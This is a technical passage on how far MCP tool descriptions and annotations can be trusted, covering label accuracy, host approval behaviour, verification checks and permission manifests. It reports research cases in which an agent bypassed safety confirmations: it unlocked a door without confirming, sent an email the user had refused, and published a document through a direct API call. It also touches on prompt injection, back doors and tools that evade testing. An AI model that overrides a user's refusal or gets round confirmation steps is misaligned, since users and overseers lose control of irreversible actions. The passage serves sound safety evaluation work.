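Apple and Google have tried something similar with apps. Developers fill in a short, standard label about what data their app collects and why, and the app store shows it before anyone downloads the app. These labels are therefore more likely than most tool descriptions to reach people before they decide whether to use the software, and the standard categories make the labels easier to compare.

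Many app privacy labels are wrong. *Lalaine (2022)* compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the apps' code and the data they sent. It found that 67% of the labels were inconsistent with what the apps did, according to the summary in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy (2023)*, and that most apps failed to disclose all the data they collected or all their reasons for collecting it. The Mozilla Foundation looked at 40 top Android apps and found that almost 80% had labels that conflicted with the app's own privacy policy. In those cases, the label, the policy or both must have been wrong or incomplete.

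The 67% doesn't mean app labels are five times less accurate than tool descriptions. An app may collect many kinds of data for many purposes, and a single omission can make its label inconsistent. The researchers also watched what the apps sent, whereas Shi and colleagues only read the servers' code.

The reasons for the errors may still apply to MCP tools, however. *Honesty is the Best Policy (2023)* cites evidence that demand for an app falls when its label discloses that it collects sensitive information, which gives developers a reason to omit the disclosure. It also cites a 66-week study that found likely under-reporting by developers who had to add a label to release an update. If an MCP registry required every tool to list its side effects, many developers might likewise enter "none".

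When researchers showed people example labels, participants found them useful, but some considered them vague and many didn't trust them. Their distrust was reasonable, but it wasn't enough to identify which labels were false.

Researchers could find out because they had copies of the apps and could watch the data leaving the phone. They can do the same with an MCP server that runs on their own computer, but not with a server or A2A agent that runs on its owner's machines.

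## Hints, enforced limits and ways to check a description

The library could stop `renew_loan` from charging anyone, without changing its description, by making its payment system refuse charges from the MCP server. This would protect members from surprise fees whether or not they had read the description.

The description is a hint. It informs a decision, such as whether to approve a call, so if it is false, somebody decides on bad information. The payment system's refusal is a contract, which is enforced, so a tool's attempt to break it fails. According to Model Context Protocol, a claim that is useful only if it is true should be a contract. It belongs in the permission system or in the software that runs the tool, not in a field that the tool's author fills in.

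### The four behavioral annotations

MCP's annotations are hints. The March 2025 revision of the specification introduced them, and four of them make true-or-false claims about what a tool does. Model Context Protocol matches each one to something a client could do with it:

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | What a client can do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
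| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additive | True | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | Examine the output for untrusted content |

A client that follows the default annotation values treats a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data and reach the outside world, so setting `destructiveHint` to true gives the client no new information. Annotations can change the client's behavior only if they describe the tool as safer than the defaults do, and the client would need to trust them to act on them.

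Even honest annotations can miss what matters to the user. The developer of `renew_loan` could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false, because a later due date and a new charge don't delete anything. `openWorldHint` could also be false, because the tool deals only with the library's own systems. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how popular hosts handle tool calls in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They found that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, skips its approval prompt when both hints are false, so the member would pay the fee without being asked.

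The vocabulary also has gaps for handling failures. Suppose a renewal times out and the agent can't tell whether the library has charged the fee. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that no annotation describes how a client can look up the outcome or reverse it. With `idempotentHint`, the server can claim only that trying again is safe. If that claim is wrong, the member may pay twice.

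### What is a flag worth if nobody can trust it?

This question came up when the annotations were still a proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

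As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for the C# software kit, is closer to Hosmer's position, since it tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

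Hosmer's rule is reasonable for an unknown server. A dishonest author can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a client that relies on the label will skip the only prompt that might have stopped the deletion. But a company that runs its own servers has more reason to worry about mistakes than dishonesty, and the annotations can save its employees from approving hundreds of harmless searches.

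A host can also combine annotations with other information. In the earlier example, a stranger's email led an agent to send a login code to a website through two honestly described tools. A host could require approval for any tool with `openWorldHint` set to true once a session has read private data. The hint would then help with a danger that neither tool's description could cover. The hint would still have to be true, or the host would need other evidence about where the tool sends data.

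The compromise does not specify how a client decides which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol, most clients treat every installed server as trusted. Under that policy, the rule about untrusted servers would rarely apply to the servers people use. Anyone who installed `postmark-mcp`, for example, would have trusted its annotations too.

### How many tools have annotations, and which hosts act on them

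Estimates of how many tools have annotations vary widely by sample. Trofimov and Novikov collected definitions of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry in July 2026, and 74.0% had at least one of the four annotations. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and annotated all of them. Without that publisher, the figure was 52.8%. In Afsar's random sample of servers that run on the user's computer, it was 41.2%. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%).

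Afsar's servers had annotations on either all of their tools (72 servers) or none (122 servers). This suggests that developers often decide on annotations for the whole server, or get them by default from the software that generates it, rather than choosing them for each tool. Some annotations also convey little. Trofimov and Novikov found `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but it has no meaning for read-only tools. Only 12.9% of tools had a value that applied, and 3.1% were marked as destructive.

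Most hosts ignore that declaration. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts, including 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. By default, 32 of the hosts, including all the kits, had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call. Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing on 39 of the 41, because each host either already asked for approval or never did. The exceptions were Codex CLI and Qwen Code, which has a model classify the calls.

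Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools on registry servers have no confirmation step of their own. One server for the mapping program QGIS turns its confirmation off by default because its author assumes that MCP clients already control destructive calls. That assumption is reasonable given the specification's advice to clients, but it is wrong for most of the hosts in the study.

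Yao and colleagues then paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, after weighting, the call would go ahead without enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, whose behavior the researchers took from documentation, lowers this to 47.5%. If every application followed MCP's cautious defaults and asked for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive, the 60.7% would fall to 5.4%.

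The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools with reassuring labels. Some of these labels may be neither lies nor mistakes, because the study counted sending messages and moving money as destructive, while MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive". The 5.4% is too low for destructive tools as a whole, because the program that selected the tools missed many of them. Including those raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

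With the change, users of the applications would have to approve calls in 82.6% of pairs involving tools that looked destructive but weren't, up from 32.5%. People readily approve repeated prompts, so some of the added protection would probably wear off.

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity, which could help a host detect when a session combines private data, content from strangers and outside communication. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, set up a group to consider such ideas together and listed four proposals, all still drafts. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification.

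As of December, the July 2026 specification is the latest, and its page on tools describes none of the proposed additions. Trofimov and Novikov still counted four behavioral annotations in September. One of the group's open questions is whether annotations should be able to change between calls. That would suit `renew_loan`, which charges a fee only when the book is overdue, because a fixed annotation has to cover both cases.

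### What each check can establish

A host that doesn't want to rely on the author's word has several ways to check it, and each answers a different question:

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The definition and the calls have the right form | Whether the description is true |
| Comparing the text with source code | The code does something the text omits, or lacks something the text claims | What private code and outside services do |
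| Behavioral testing | What the tool did in the cases tested | What it does in other cases, or when nobody is testing it |
| Registry review | The server met the registry's rules on the day of the review | Anything the rules don't cover, and later changes |
| Sandboxing and permission limits | The tool can't go beyond the limits, if the enforcement works | Whether it does its job, or misuses what it is allowed to do |

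Schema validation is the easiest check to run, but nearly every tool passes it, so it can't distinguish faithful descriptions from false ones. Afsar found no fatal schema errors in 2,766 tools.

Comparing a description with the source code can show whether the description is true, as the detector built by Shi and colleagues does, but whoever runs the check needs the code. By Afsar's count, the share of servers in the official registry that were available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% between 14 July and 22 August 2026. If the operator of a remote server keeps the code private, outsiders can't run this check. Publishing the code helps only partly, since outsiders still can't confirm that the operator runs the published version.

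Testers can check a tool without seeing its code by calling it and observing what it does. *ProbeID* (2026) tested this approach on pairs of tools with identical text. In one pair, the genuine tool replaced a stored value when it received a new one, while the impostor silently kept the old value. Writing a value, updating it and reading it back identified the right tool every time. However, a tool with a back door that opens only for an attacker's secret password would pass, since no tester would think to try that password. The impostors in the experiment were also not designed to detect tests and behave well during them.

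Rare behavior is a problem even with an honest provider. If a tool does something unexpected in a share r of calls, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

```
P(miss)  =  (1 − r)ⁿ
```

If 2% of renewals were for overdue books, fifty random test renewals would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing the fee. A tester who thought to try an overdue book would need only one renewal, but would have to check the member's account as well as the tool's reply.

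Registry review is often less demanding than it sounds. Publishers supply the official registry's information about their own servers. In Afsar's sample of 400 listings marked as active, 150 never started, so a listing isn't even evidence that the software runs. Automatic scanning may not add much certainty either. Afsar cites a study of MCP security scanners in which researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand and confirmed fewer than half. A registry could still do more than a user can, for instance by requiring test accounts or removing a server after complaints.

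Sandboxing, the last check, limits what a tool can do whether or not its description is true. Without a sandbox, a server on the user's computer normally has the same file access as the user, as *My Credentials, Please* (2026) explains, and approving a call doesn't confine the server to any folder. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running each server in a container with read-only files by default, network access only to approved addresses, and caps on memory, disk and processor use.

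A container with no network access would block the undisclosed upload by the PDF converter described earlier. The conversion would fail too, so the user would find out that the tool needed the internet. But `postmark-mcp` had to contact Postmark to send any email, and the blind copy was part of the same request, so a list of approved network addresses would have let it through. The user's sandbox has no effect on a remote server, though the user can limit the data and login permissions that the server receives.

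### Do safety rules written in prose hold?

Some descriptions include safety promises, such as "always confirm before deleting". Li, Wen and colleagues tested how well such promises hold for agent skills. A skill is a package with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and prose instructions. The agent first sees the name and description, then reads the rest if a task seems to match.

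For Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, the starting point was all 13,433 skills on the OpenClaw marketplace on 7 March 2026. They kept 402 that had explicit safety rules, could change something, handled sensitive resources and included code that could run. Their method is a form of fuzzing, which means trying many varied inputs on a program to see which ones make it misbehave:

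1. A language model reads the skill's rules and turns each into a pattern that must not occur. "Deletes require user confirmation" becomes a path from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between.
2. A model writes requests that an ordinary user might make, and varies them. One variation adds urgency ("Fire alarm! Delete Draft v2 NOW!") and another claims somebody else's consent ("My wife already said yes").
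3. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries out each request three times in a sandbox, where harmful actions are only simulated.
4. The software records the agent's steps as a graph and searches it for the forbidden patterns.
5. Requests that come close to a violation guide the next round, for up to 50 rounds per skill.

The method found violations in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%) and took an average of 11 minutes per skill. Communication skills had the highest rate, at 34.7%. The researchers also found previously unknown violations with security consequences in 26 skills that people were using. Maintainers or the marketplace had confirmed three of these before the paper was submitted.

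One was in a smart-home skill whose rules required the agent to confirm with the user before it locked or unlocked a door. When the simulated user asked it to unlock the front door, the agent did so at once, using a general-purpose command that skipped the skill's confirmation script. That script waited for an answer typed at a keyboard, which an agent doesn't have, and treated a missing answer as a yes.

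In another case, the agent showed a summary of an email and asked for confirmation. The user refused, but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by supplying the details. The skill's instructions were to ask for a "yes", but they didn't define what counted as one or what to do after a refusal.

A third skill, for managing documents, required a special flag for publishing. The agent tried the documented command with the flag, but the command didn't exist. It then sent a request directly to the web service, which published the document without confirmation. Fan and colleagues counted workarounds like this as successes when they completed the task, although this one bypassed the safety rule.

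These failures occurred even when the rules were clearly written. Another model rated the rules for clarity, and in 46 of the 120 skills with violations it rated every rule as well written. In ten skills, the safety rules came late in the file, after the commands they were meant to restrict, and agents had often started work before reaching the rules.

The 29.9% figure covers only skills with explicit safety rules and risky operations. It counts a skill if the search found even one request that led to a violation, so it doesn't measure how often users would encounter one. Some of the requests were borderline. For example, a person who answers "Whatever, just go ahead" may well mean to consent, even if the skill's rules require the word "yes".

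There are also technical reasons for caution. The researchers merged the records of three runs, which could in principle create a path that no single run followed. The system also looked for a few general dangers, such as unconfirmed deletion, even when a skill had no written rule about them. On the other hand, 50 rounds can't find every violation, so the other 282 skills may still have some.

The study is good evidence that a safety rule in prose can fail without an attacker, and that reading the rule won't reliably show that it will fail. It is weaker evidence of how often such rules fail with current models, since it used one model from early 2026. A better model might ask before unlocking the door, but a lock that stayed locked until the owner pressed a button on their phone would not depend on the model.

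### Writing the description from the permissions

If software enforces a limit, it can also describe that limit. *AgentBound* (2025) proposes a system that comes close to this. Each MCP server has a manifest with a short English description and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files. Before the server runs, these general capabilities must be converted into specific permissions. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, the system stops the run.

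A host could generate a sentence for the user from each permission. Let P be the set of effects that the permissions allow. In the notation for description-code inconsistency, Ψ_act is the set of effects that the code has and Ψ_claim is the set that the description discloses:

```
the system enforces:          Ψ_act  ⊆  P
the host writes the text:     Ψ_claim  =  P
so:                           Ψ_act  ⊆  Ψ_claim
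```

The tool then can't have an undisclosed effect of any kind that the permissions cover. For `renew_loan`, the text might read "Can change due dates. Can add charges to a member's account. Cannot contact other services." The description now includes the possible fee even if the developer forgot about it, because the tool couldn't charge a fee without permission to add charges.

This guarantee applies only to the generated sentences. In AgentBound, the developer still writes the English description as free prose to help human reviewers, and nothing enforces it. Text generated from a declaration can also be wrong. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) announced that the company computes its tools' annotations from a field in which each action declares an effect, such as "read" or "delete". This keeps the annotations consistent with the declaration, but they will be wrong if the declaration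 is wrong.

Permissions describe only what a tool could do, so text generated from them mainly loses the meaning of the tool's actions. It leaves out that a renewal lasts 14 days, that the fee applies only to overdue books, and when a model should choose this tool over another. It can also overstate what the tool does, since permission to search cloud storage doesn't mean the code can search it.

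The text is also less informative when the permissions are broad. If an operator grants every server access to all files and the whole internet, every description will contain the same accurate but alarming sentence, and people will learn to skip it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a manifest with narrower permissions, each of which has an explicit scope and expires after a set time. Someone has to work out those scopes for every server, and a scope that is too narrow will break the tool.

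### Keeping free prose and auditing it

The alternative is to let developers write what they like and have auditors check it regularly. Descriptions can then keep the purpose, advice and exceptions that models need to choose tools well and people need to understand what a tool is for. Auditors can also catch problems a permission system can't represent, such as a currency tool described as a weather service.

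This route gives no assurance between audits. If the library introduced its fee in March and its next audit was in January, the description would be false for ten months, and pinning the text by its hash wouldn't reveal this. More frequent audits would shorten the gap but cost more, and the official registry was growing by about 195 servers a day in the summer of 2026. Auditors would have to rely on automatic detectors for most of these servers, and would still need access to private code.

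Auditors also have to judge which omissions matter. A permission system partly avoids this problem by listing everything it allows. But audits can discourage exaggeration if providers lose something when an auditor catches them.

The two routes suit different claims, so there is little reason not to use both. Software can generate statements about what a tool can change, where it can send data and whether it can spend money. Developers can write the rest, and auditors can focus on claims that people rely on but permissions don't cover, such as "this fee is refundable".

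A host can impose this division on servers that run on the user's computer. For a remote server or an A2A agent, the operator would have to enforce the permissions and let an outsider confirm that they are enforced. MCP already allows a server to list only the tools that a caller's login permits, so a member with read-only access might never see `renew_loan`. But the operator's software decides what that login permits, and the member can't inspect that software.
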